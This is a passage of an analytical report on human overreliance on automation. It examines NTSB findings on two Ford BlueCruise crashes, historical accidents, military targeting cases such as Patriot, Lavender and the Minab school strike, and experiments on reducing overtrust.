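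The test shows that she could have used a phone without getting an alert. Any claim that she did is an inference from one picture and her failure to react. Her phone records show no call or text at the time of the crash, and nobody managed to examine the phone itself for other activity.

She had also been drinking. NTSB used a hospital blood test taken about three and a half hours after the crash to estimate that her blood alcohol at the time of the crash was 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. Another test found the active ingredient of cannabis, but the laboratory had no record of when the sample was taken, so the result is weak evidence of her condition while driving. She told police that the car was in "auto drive" and going no faster than 64 mph.

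### What overreliance explains

In San Antonio, the Ford driver showed no signs of drinking, the hazard was in view for 12 seconds, and the gaze data show why he missed it. In Philadelphia, alcohol alone could explain why the driver failed to respond, since drunk drivers also hit stopped cars without any automation. The NTSB bases its case for overreliance on the earlier alert and on how she apparently held her phone to avoid alerts. But it could not establish how well she knew BlueCruise, and people may hold a phone at the top of the wheel just to keep the road in view. Overreliance is still a plausible part of the explanation.

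The effect of her speed is easier to calculate. A driver on the curved road could see the Elantra from at least 524 feet (160 m) away. With the reaction time and braking assumed in the earlier example, a car needs about 123 m to stop from her speed of 72.4 mph and 59 m from the 45 mph limit. A sober, attentive driver would therefore have had about one second to spare at her speed and five seconds at the limit.

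Even that may be generous, because a Hyundai Genesis ahead of her swerved around the stopped cars shortly before she reached them and may have hidden them until then. If the Elantra came into view only three seconds before impact, a driver going 72 mph could not have stopped in time but might have steered around it. The Ford's main BlueCruise recorder kept only the last two seconds before the crash, so investigators couldn't tell when the view cleared.

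The cars' failure to brake had little to do with the drivers. Both cars were going too fast for the cruise control to respond to a stationary vehicle. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, was switched on in both cars, but Ford told investigators that it would not expect the current generation of such systems, which combine radar and a camera, to brake for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. In Philadelphia, the sensors registered a stationary vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence of 0, and braking required a confidence of 5. In San Antonio, the recorder for this data saved nothing from the crash.

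Overreliance therefore explains, at most, why drivers did not compensate for a limit that Ford knew about and had built into the system. Even with an inattentive driver, late braking by the car would have made the crash less severe. NTSB calculates that hard braking from 146 feet (45 m) away would have cut the San Antonio impact speed from about 74 mph to 39 mph. In the crash study NTSB cites, the risk of serious or fatal injury in a rear-end collision is about 76% at the higher speed and under 1% at the lower one.

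### The findings and Ford's reply

NTSB gave the probable cause of the San Antonio crash as the driver's failure to respond because of distraction, probably by the navigation system, "stemming from overreliance" on the automation. The car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane contributed. For the Philadelphia crash, NTSB listed alcohol first, its effects possibly made worse by cannabis, followed by distraction stemming from overreliance and misuse. The contributing factors were the driver's speed and the way Ford had combined BlueCruise with its speed-limit system, which drivers could leave off or set to allow 20 mph over the limit. NTSB's press release put both crashes under one headline about overreliance, which fits the San Antonio crash much better than the Philadelphia crash.

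NTSB made six new recommendations. It asked Ford to make its driver monitoring count repeated short glances, tell a look at the road from a look at a phone held in front of it, and give alerts sooner. It also asked Ford to keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is on, and to limit speeding. It asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds. The other three recommendations went to NHTSA:

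- set requirements for driver monitoring in all new cars with partial automation
- make those cars record what the automation was doing before a crash
- make them notify the manufacturer of serious crashes

The board asked for better crash data from automated cars in 2017, after its first investigation of a fatal crash involving a partially automated car. It has since closed those requests as unmet and replaced them with new ones.

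Some of the measures it wants already exist in Europe. Euro NCAP, a safety-rating programme, checks for a warning when a driver's glances away from the road total 10 seconds within a 30-second period. The count resets only when the driver looks at the road for two seconds. Under that rule, the San Antonio driver might well have received an earlier or more persistent warning, depending on whether he looked at the road for two full seconds between his two alerts.

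In a statement carried by ArcaMax, Ford's spokesperson, Amy Mast, said the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". She called alcohol "a key factor in these incidents" and said that Ford would seriously consider the recommendations. The claim about defects is defensible only in the narrow sense, used in the SAE standard discussed earlier, that a system has not malfunctioned if it misses a hazard because of its design limits. NTSB did find design deficiencies, including that drivers can turn off emergency braking while BlueCruise is on. The remark about alcohol is true of both crashes, but in San Antonio the drunk driver was in the stationary Honda. According to the journalist David Shepardson, NHTSA said it had three investigations of BlueCruise pending and would review the recommendations.

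### Three older accidents

The same board investigated three well-known accidents in which people also had information that contradicted the automation.

In June 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* was sailing from Bermuda to Boston when the cable to its satellite-navigation antenna came loose, about an hour after departure. The receiver began estimating the position from speed and heading, and marked the change only with small letters on its display. The autopilot steered by these estimates for more than 30 hours (Lee and See give 24), while wind and current pushed the ship sideways. A second, radio-based navigation system had the correct position, but the officers did not compare the two. One officer saw a buoy on radar about where he expected one and assumed it was the right one. When the next buoy failed to appear, another officer reported passing it anyway. The ship ran aground near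 Nantucket, about 17 miles from where the officers thought it was, but nobody died.

Asiana Airlines flight 214 was on a visual approach to San Francisco in July 2013. The pilot flying had selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start to climb, so he disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust back to idle. As a result, the automatic throttle no longer controlled speed, but he believed it still did. The speed fell from a target of 137 knots to about 103. The airspeed display showed the drop, and lights beside the runway showed that the aircraft was too low. The three pilots in the cockpit reacted too late, and the Boeing 777 struck a sea wall. Three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board attributed the poor monitoring of airspeed to expectation, workload, fatigue and reliance on automation.

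In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a safety operator at the wheel. Its sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. The operator could have seen the woman, but had been looking down at a television programme streaming on a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board blamed the operator's inattention, Uber's poor supervision of its operators and its failure to guard against complacency.

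"Overreliance" covers three different mistakes in these accidents. The ship's officers had many hours to notice the error and plenty of evidence of it, but they interpreted that evidence to fit what the automation showed, which is close to textbook automation bias. The Asiana pilot misunderstood what the automatic throttle was doing, and the Uber operator wasn't watching the road. Comparing two navigation systems every hour would have prevented the *Royal Majesty*'s grounding, but a similar check would not have helped in Tempe.

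### When the driver overrides the system

A crash in a car with automation does not necessarily involve overreliance. In a Tesla crash in Katy, Texas, in June 2026, the driver overrode the system by pressing the accelerator, according to preliminary findings. A driver who presses the accelerator is not leaving the car to work unchecked. He may have pressed the wrong pedal or meant to speed up, neither of which requires trust in the automation. In the two Fords, by contrast, the recorders show no pressure on either pedal in the last five seconds. The Tesla findings could change, and they do not establish what the driver was trying to do.

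In September 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation of openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners add to cars made by other companies. The investigation is only weeks old, and opening it was not a finding that the software is defective or that drivers relied on it too much. If NHTSA examines individual crashes, evidence may be harder to gather than it was for BlueCruise, because the car's own recorders may not show what added software was doing. Even for BlueCruise, NTSB needed Ford's help to establish that the system was on.

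### What case reports leave out

Investigators study failures, and they do not learn of all of them. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, when investigators contacted the company about it. The investigators had heard of the Philadelphia crash only because a state police officer asked whether they had any experience with BlueCruise. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla, whose cars report many crashes automatically, reported 2,439 partial-automation crashes to NHTSA, about 85% of the total from all manufacturers, while Ford reported 35.

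Even a large number of crash reports on automated cars cannot show whether automation makes drivers less attentive. Suppose drivers look away from the road 20% of the time, with or without automation, and looking away makes a crash ten times as likely. Drivers would then have been looking away in about 71% of crashes, with or without automation. Someone who read only the reports on automated cars would find inattention in most of them, even though automation had not made drivers less attentive.

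Hindsight also makes a hazard look more obvious than it was. Readers of the San Antonio report know from the first page that a Honda is in the centre lane, but the driver had no reason to expect it on a nearly empty motorway. In a laboratory study that NTSB cites, people who watched brief clips of road scenes missed 57% of the sudden, obvious hazards when only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard.

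Two other drivers came upon the same stopped cars shortly before the Fords did. One, driving a Chevrolet without cruise control, narrowly avoided the Honda and did not remember seeing any lights on it. The other, driving the Genesis in Philadelphia, missed the Elantra but lost control and hit the barriers. It was therefore possible, though not easy, to avoid the stopped cars, but two drivers are far too few to show how often an ordinary driver would have crashed.

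The largest gap in the evidence from crash investigations is the cases where driver supervision worked. In the part of the San Antonio trip covered by Ford's continuous data, the car twice prompted the driver to put his hands back on the wheel, and both times he did so within two seconds. Investigators know this only because he crashed later. If another BlueCruise user had noticed the Honda that evening and changed lanes, there would have been no crash to investigate, and nobody would have recorded the successful supervision.

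## Reports from military operations

Armed forces investigate some of their mistakes as thoroughly as the NTSB investigates crashes, but they publish much less of what they find. The evidence from wars therefore ranges from long official inquiries to press reports based on the accounts of a few unnamed soldiers.

The cause of a mistake is also harder to identify. Suppose the officer from the first section approves the strike on the house, and a family dies. He may have trusted the software's wrong output when he had the means to doubt it. But the phone records may have been wrong from the start, so that a careful human analyst would have recommended the same house. His orders may have told him to accept the software's recommendations. Or he may have had 30 seconds and no way to get a newer picture. Several of these can be true at once, but only the first is clearly overtrust on his part.

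### Patriot batteries in 2003

On 23 March 2003, days into the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning to base, killing both crew members. Patriot is a ground-based missile system that tracks and classifies whatever its radar detects. It had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The battery's crew believed it was coming at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

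In findings published in 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry said Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world and not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so its crew had little access to the wider air picture. Their training taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had held their fire, Patriot would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

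All four explanations apply here. The crew trusted a wrong output, but the silent transponder was consistent with a missile, they had been trained to believe the system, and they had very little time, so it is hard to blame them much. It was mainly the people who wrote the criteria and the training who had overtrusted Patriot.

On 2 April another Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had misidentified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic and that the army had trained operators to trust the software. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control.

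The task force also explained why even a very accurate system would shoot down friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and there were about 60 Patriot units. If every unit could have seen every sortie, there would have been about 2.5 million encounters with friendly aircraft. Patriot engaged only nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. If the system mistook a friendly aircraft for a missile once in 100,000 encounters, it would have reported about 25 false missiles, nearly three for every real one. A crew told only that the system was right 99.999% of the time would not have known that most of its missile tracks could be false.

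### The *Vincennes* and the *Gettysburg*

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 in the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board the airliner. Rear Admiral William Fogarty's official investigation examined data recorded by Aegis, the ship's combat system, which showed an aircraft climbing through about 12,000 feet and transmitting a civilian code. The crew had reported an Iranian F-14 fighter that was descending towards them and gaining speed. People often cite the case as an example of overtrust in automation, but the investigation found something close to the reverse, since the crew's reports contradicted the system's data.

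Fogarty's team found that Aegis had worked as designed, and attributed the error to stress, fixation on the task and the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. The ship was also fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and the captain had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire.

Aegis made the mistake easier to make. Its large displays did not show altitude, so people had to read it from small numerals and work out whether it was rising. An operator had also picked up a military transponder code, probably from another aircraft on the ground at the airport the airliner had just left. According to a later theory, Aegis had reassigned the airliner's first track number to a US aircraft that was descending, and somebody asked about the old number. If so, part of the crew's belief came from correct data about the wrong aircraft.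 Either way, a closer look at the display would have helped the captain, whereas a general warning against trusting Aegis would have made matters worse.

On 22 December 2024 the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistook two US Navy jets returning from Yemen for anti-ship missiles, Task & Purpose reported. It fired at both and destroyed one, whose crew ejected. According to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*, a legal officer elsewhere in the cruiser's group saw a friendly marking on a contact that others had treated as a missile. Investigators concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness" and that his decision to fire was "neither reasonable nor prudent", in passages quoted by The Washington Times (2025). The friendly marking suggests that at least one system in the group identified the contact correctly, but it does not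 establish what the captain's own displays showed. The case could therefore involve a wrong output, a failure to share a correct one, or both.

### Petrov's doubt

The best-known case of a person correctly rejecting a machine's warning occurred on 26 September 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five intercontinental missiles. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, declined to report a confirmed attack because he thought a real first strike would involve hundreds of missiles or more. The warning was false because the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds, as Arab News recounts.

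The satellite warning was false, but protocol told Petrov to pass it on, and he had only minutes to decide. He said 30 years later that if he had sent the report up the chain, "nobody would have said a word against it". He doubted the warning partly because it didn't fit his view of how a nuclear war would start, which didn't depend on the satellites. The targeting officer has no equivalent reason to doubt a system that identifies one more house as a target.

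Petrov's success is weak evidence that people reliably catch false warnings. One success in one attempt is statistically compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 2.5% to 100%. An officer who disbelieved every alarm would also have been right that night, but wrong in a real attack. The story is famous because of how it ended, and there is no list of officers who accepted a false warning that someone else caught later. Petrov also may not have prevented a war on his own, since the officers above him would have had to believe the warning too.

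### Lavender

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call* reported on Lavender, a system that they said rated Palestinians in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Their main sources, six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war, and that the army let officers use the system's lists without examining the underlying intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man.

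According to the officers, the army had checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. Some of the errors involved people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one. If the same rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 would have been marked wrongly, though the army did not attack everyone on it. Checking that a target is a man would catch very few of these mistakes, because a man marked by mistake would still pass.

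The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the legal definitions. The two accounts conflict on what the software did, but less directly on what officers did, since the military could have required an independent examination and officers could still have spent only 20 seconds on it.

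The *Washington Post* reported in December 2024 that soldiers were required to corroborate Lavender's predictions with intelligence from human sources, but that commanders relaxed this requirement during the war and some soldiers skipped it. It also reported that senior officers disagreed about the quality of AI-derived intelligence and whether it was getting enough scrutiny. On this account, practice varied between units and over time, so the 20-second figure may be accurate for only some officers.

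Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, presents Lavender as a case of human overreliance, but that description is incomplete if the *+972* account is right. An army that measures a 10% error rate and then tells its officers to proceed has decided to accept that many mistakes, which is different from overestimating the system. An officer who approves a name in 20 seconds is following that decision. The policy is then mainly at fault, and training officers to be more sceptical would change little unless commanders also gave them the time and authority to refuse. Commanders may still have overtrusted the system if they assumed that the error rate from one early sample would stay the same when the system's threshold and the people it covered changed.

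### Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The fullest account of the targeting is a Bloomberg investigation, published in the Los Angeles Times as *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). It relies on unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry. Many later stories repeat Bloomberg's account and so do not independently confirm it.

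Sources report different death tolls, partly because they describe the same number differently. The Los Angeles Times gives more than 150 dead, at least 123 of them children. Arab News gives at least 168 dead, most of them children. The Iranian newspaper Kayhan, citing the Fars news agency, also gives 168 dead and says that about 120 were pupils. Lyngaas (2026), in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, attributes a toll of at least 168 children to Iranian state media. This is probably the total death toll misreported as the number of children, since the Los Angeles Times and Kayhan both put the number of children at roughly 120.

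There is strong evidence that the data was out of date. Commercial satellite images show that by 2017 walls and separate entrances divided the school from a neighbouring military base, and by 2018 it had brightly painted walls and play markings. The officials said the US military's records still classified the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but logged them in a system that did not connect to the main targeting database. With that classification, the school could have ended up on a target list even if people had drawn it up entirely by hand.

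The role of the Maven Smart System is much less clear. Maven, made by Palantir, combines more than 150 kinds of data and lets commanders manage targets from first detection to strike. Planners entered the Minab site into it with other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Public accounts do not show whether an AI model or people using the software ranked the site. The US has not disclosed whether it used AI in that strike.

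The most direct evidence of overtrust is the officials' statement that some staff at Central Command, which ran the war, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. It is unclear why they expected this. Palantir denies responsibility for identifying deficiencies in the data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that Maven did not do this before. If so, the staff relied on Maven for a check it did not perform, which fits the definition of overtrust. But nobody has shown that the people who approved the school as a target were among those staff, or that they would have opened a newer picture if they had known Maven did not make this check.

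Time was also short. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and the officials said that much of the work of preparing target lists, which used to take staff hours, took several minutes in Maven. The time pressure was partly a choice. If checking recent pictures took half an hour per target, 63 analysts could have checked 1,000 targets in one eight-hour shift. The Pentagon had instead cut Central Command's team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. No rule required such a team to review the site, and nobody from one did. Retired general Jack Shanahan, who led the original Maven project, said there was no excuse for failing to verify the intelligence, according to The Decoder. He added that targeting had withered as a career, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people for it.

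UN investigators were harsher, concluding that the United States "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target and that this went beyond negligence. They found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, as Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* also reports. Kayhan reports that, in the UN team's view, the US went ahead despite knowing of a considerable risk of hitting a civilian building. If so, an undetected database error can't fully explain the strike.

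The Pentagon's findings could settle some of this. The inquiry began in March 2026, and for several months officials described it as nearly complete. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported a plan to delay the report's release until after the midterm elections at the earliest, while a Pentagon official said the investigation was continuing. A House defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the report to a committee within 30 days of completing it.

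### The Chinese ship

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays a September 2026 CNN story that a false intelligence report had nearly led US forces to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East that spring. An analyst at Special Operations Command put intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced the false finding that the ship carried nuclear weapons components. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, and circulated it. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and found the mistake.

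The story rests on four anonymous sources. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN, and no official finding has since confirmed or corrected the account.

Keating says the incident appears to be a textbook case of automation bias, but notes that nobody has publicly explained how the analyst used the AI or how officials discovered the error. The analyst may have accepted the chatbot's answer without looking at the manifest, or may have checked the manifest and misread an ambiguous entry, or the manifest may have been misleading.

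The report's recipients made a different mistake, if any. According to Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder*, they treated it as regular intelligence and apparently learned only on closer inspection that AI had helped produce it. They trusted an analyst and a familiar format. They could hardly have overtrusted a chatbot they did not know had been used, so telling officers to be wary of AI would not have helped unless the report had also disclosed its use.

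Officials familiar with the government's AI tools told CNN that there was no single standard for checking the tools' output. Novosti's *Umalo da izbije rat SAD i Kine*, a Serbian summary of CNN's report, adds that sources described pressure on analysts to produce intelligence faster and said younger analysts may trust the tools too readily. These conditions could plausibly lead to overreliance, but the sources were describing intelligence work in general, not the analyst in this incident. A check did work in this case, although very late.

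### Why an approval button proves little

Two days before CNN's story, witnesses told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the US House of Representatives, that a person pressing an approval button does not prove human control. They worried that approval may become a formality when AI-assisted decisions are made faster than people can verify them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, Military Times).

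The US military says that people make the final decision. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told senators in the spring that "AI is not making lethal decisions", Lyngaas reported. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, said that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Both statements can be true even if the witnesses are right, because Hegseth and Cooper were describing who has the authority to decide. The officer who approves the house in the first section has full authority over the strike, but overreliance depends on what the officer examines before approving it.

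Existing rules do little to close this gap. The Pentagon's directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it covers autonomous functions in weapons and largely excludes software that only recommends targets. Emil Michael, the defence under secretary for research, told a Senate hearing in May 2026 that the directive "absolutely needs updating", according to The Cipher Brief's *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and the Pentagon’s $55 Billion Bet on Future War*. He was talking mainly about new autonomous weapons, not about how carefully officers check advice. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, argues that Western armies cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should redesign it, starting by agreeing which judgements humans must still make.

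### Records that would show overreliance

An army could use its own records to address much of the witnesses' concern. The most useful records would show how long officers spend on each decision, what share of recommendations they reject, and how often those rejections are right. The table shows three invented units that each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong.

| Unit | Typical time per decision | Rejected | Rejections that were right | Wrong recommendations approved |
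|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 seconds | 10 | 5 (50%) | 95 |
| B | 20 minutes | 100 | 10 (10%) | 90 |
| C | 5 minutes | 100 | 70 (70%) | 30 |

Unit B is no better than chance at picking out errors, since a tenth of all the recommendations were wrong and so were a tenth of those it rejected. An inspector who saw only the columns for time spent and recommendations rejected might still think it the most careful, because it spends the most time and rejects as many as Unit C. Unit A does better than chance, but it rejects so few recommendations that it stops almost none of the errors.

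Decision times are hard to interpret on their own. Twenty seconds is too short to read a file, but it may be enough for a decision if another team has spent a day on the target and the officer knows it. A log of the pictures and documents each person opened would help distinguish these cases.

A rejection rate is more informative when the army also knows the system's error rate. If 10% of recommendations are wrong and officers reject 1% of all recommendations, they approve at least nine-tenths of the wrong ones, even if every rejection is correct. This calculation can't be done from the reports about Lavender, because they give an error rate and a decision time but not the number of names officers refused.

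The accuracy of rejections is the hardest to measure, because armies seldom learn whether a rejection was right. Investigators would have to randomly sample both approved and rejected recommendations and check each against independent sources. The Israeli army's reported manual check of Lavender shows that such sampling is possible. A sample of 300 with 10% errors would put the true rate between about 7% and 14%, which is precise enough to be useful. Showing whether officers' decisions improved on the software's would take a larger sample.

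Some record-keeping requirements exist. Toh (2025), in *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, describes a clause in the US defence bill of December 2025 that requires intelligence agencies to "track and evaluate performance" of their AI. That would help to establish the error rate, but the clause doesn't cover whether the people using the AI catch its mistakes. In November 2026 Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing what lawmakers should ask the Pentagon about AI targeting and its safeguards for civilians. One useful question about Minab is whether anyone who approved the site had opened a satellite picture taken after 2017.

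## Trials of ways to reduce overtrust

Records like these would show an army that its officers miss errors, but not how to help them miss fewer. To learn how, researchers change one thing about how people work with a system, such as the training or the display, and compare their results with those of people who worked without the change.

These trials also test the proposed causes of overreliance. If people accept wrong advice less often when they are paid more for right answers, saving effort was probably part of why they accepted it. A trial that finds no effect is harder to interpret. If a lecture on automation bias has no effect on overreliance, people's beliefs about machines may not matter, or the lecture may not have changed those beliefs.

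A fair trial counts both errors, following wrong advice and rejecting good advice, because a remedy that reduces one can increase the other.

### Experience and warnings before use

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 people run a simulated industrial process with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. During training, some saw the aid miss faults, while the others were only told that it might fail. Those who had seen misses became less complacent about the alarms and made fewer omission errors, but they were just as complacent about the aid's diagnoses and made no fewer commission errors.

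People seem to have learned about the particular failure they had experienced rather than that the machine was fallible in general. If so, a driver who has seen a car ignore an obstacle in training may watch the road better, but a targeting officer would need to see convincing recommendations that turn out to be wrong. With only 24 people, the trial could also have missed a modest effect on commission errors.

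Training reduced omission errors here, which partly contradicts the statement in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The review counts both omission and commission errors as results of automation bias, but its claim fits commission errors better.

The effect of a failure may not last long. In *How Can I Trust You?* (Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek, 2025), 40 people took three motorway drives of about 15 minutes each in a simulated car with conditional automation. On the last drive, the car twice swerved into the next lane for about 20 seconds. Trust fell immediately but later recovered fully, and drivers watched the road more only while the car was swerving. Nobody had told them why the car swerved or that it would not happen again, so the full recovery of trust within one drive looks like overtrust. The experiment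 did not test training, but it suggests that one bad experience will not keep a driver watchful for months.

Describing a system's limits beforehand takes less effort than staging failures. The 2018 simulator experiment mentioned earlier tested this with 40 drivers, also using conditional automation. Some drivers read an introduction meant to raise their trust in the car, and others read one meant to lower it. Later they had to take over to avoid an obstacle. Drivers who read the trust-raising introduction took 1.15 seconds longer to take over on average, enough time for a car at 120 km/h to travel about 38 m. Six of them hit the obstacle, while none of the other drivers did. If the groups were equal in size, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in 50.

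No group got a neutral introduction, so the experiment cannot show whether the cautious version protected drivers or the enthusiastic one harmed them. If the enthusiastic one harmed them, toning down advertisements would do more good than adding warnings to the manual. Drivers in the cautious group also spent more time watching the road and less on their other task, which is a drawback because conditional automation is supposed to free them for such tasks. With partial automation, however, they would have needed to watch the road.

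However, more than a quarter of the drivers on Volvo's test track hit the obstacle despite being briefed on the system's limits, so describing the limits is not enough by itself.

There is less evidence about military training. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the comparison of West Point cadets with the public, told Defense One (2026) that the result suggests training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". But Kahn and colleagues compared two existing groups that also differed in skill and probably in motivation, which may explain the result. An academy could test the effect of training by choosing half of a class at random to work with targeting software that sometimes fails, then testing the whole class a month later with both good and bad advice.

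### Confidence scores and explanations

A confidence score can help people only if it falls when the system is likely to be wrong. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested confidence scores, with and without explanations, on 1,626 online participants. People judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered the law-school admission questions mentioned earlier. The researchers chose items on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone. Participants learned after every answer whether they had been right and earned bonuses for accuracy.

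People who saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence judged 89% of the beer reviews correctly, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI alone. People working with the AI also did better than people or the AI alone on the other two tasks.

The model's original confidence scores matched its accuracy poorly, so the researchers corrected them before showing them to anyone. The AI got 7 wrong among the 25 beer reviews with the lowest corrected scores, and only 1 wrong among the other 25. Someone who followed the AI on the 25 higher-scoring reviews and judged the rest alone, with the usual 82% accuracy, would have been right about 89% of the time, the same as the participants' actual average. This match does not show that participants used the scores that way, and the calculation assumes that the lower-scoring reviews were no harder for people than the others. No group saw the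 recommendations without the scores, so the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from the scores and how much from the advice.

Adding explanations of the AI's answers brought no further gain. For the reviews, the AI highlighted the words that had most influenced its answer. For the law questions, one of the researchers shortened a test-preparation book's explanations of the right answers and wrote arguments for the wrong answers in the same style. On the law questions and the beer reviews, the explanations helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, so the effects roughly cancelled out.

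The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people with explanations did about 5% better than people with only the confidence score. Most people could spot these mistakes without help, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that people relied on the AI less after seeing some obvious errors. This is consistent with the targeting experiments, in which people resisted bad advice better when they could judge the case for themselves.

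Bansal and colleagues also tested a display that gave arguments for the two most likely answers when the AI was unsure. People then agreed with the AI less often on those items, as intended, but their overall accuracy did not improve. Doubting the AI's answer did not give them a better one, and the same was true of Shaw and Nave's hurried participants.

Unrequested explanations may make people less sensitive to a system's reliability. *Reliable and transparent in-vehicle agents lead to higher behavioral trust* describes a test in which an agent in an automated car asked drivers to take over. When drivers had to ask for information, they complied less often with an agent that was right 67% of the time than with one that was always right. When the agents explained what was happening and why without being asked, drivers complied about equally often with both.

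### Explanations that are easy to check

An explanation is more likely to expose an error when checking it takes much less work than doing the task. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this with mazes. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested one of four possible exits from each maze. Some participants also saw the AI's route as a highlighted line. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the line could find the mistake.

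In the first study, with 340 participants, the highlighted line made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the line accepted fewer wrong exits. Their overall accuracy also rose, so they were not simply rejecting more advice in general.

Other participants got the same route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", which took much more work to match to the maze. They accepted wrong exits about as often as people who got no explanation.

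Vasconcelos and colleagues then made the errors as obvious as they could by colouring the route blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit. But each person saw only three wrong suggestions, and with so few people, the true share who would sometimes accept one could still be about a fifth.

In a further study, 114 people earned 1 cent for each correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other, and they accepted fewer wrong exits when the pay was higher. These results are good evidence that effort is one cause of overreliance, since people caught more errors both when checking became easier and when correct answers paid more. The AI was equally reliable throughout, and nobody tried to change what participants believed about it.

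Most real errors are less obvious than a line through a wall, and software that could detect its own mistakes and mark them in blue could usually avoid making them. But some warning signs in targeting are nearly as easy to check, such as the age of the newest picture. General detail, like that added in the Israeli experiment, may not make errors easier to find.

### Making people think first

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tried to stop people from accepting an AI's advice without thinking. They showed 199 online participants photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

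Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once, with an explanation. Others used one of three designs meant to force them to think. They had to answer before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to ask for it. The table shows how well people identified the ingredient to remove. The figures for meals where the AI was right are calculated from the other results.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Designs that force thought |
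|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct when the AI was right | about 40% | about 72% | about 67% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs clearly reduced reliance on wrong advice, but overall accuracy hardly changed. People seem to have used correct advice, which was three times as common, slightly less, although that five-point difference could easily be due to chance.

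The participants' larger problem was using the AI too little. Anyone who had always followed it would have identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals, compared with the 57% that people achieved with the forcing designs. Results from only the cases where the AI gave wrong advice would have suggested that overreliance was the whole problem.

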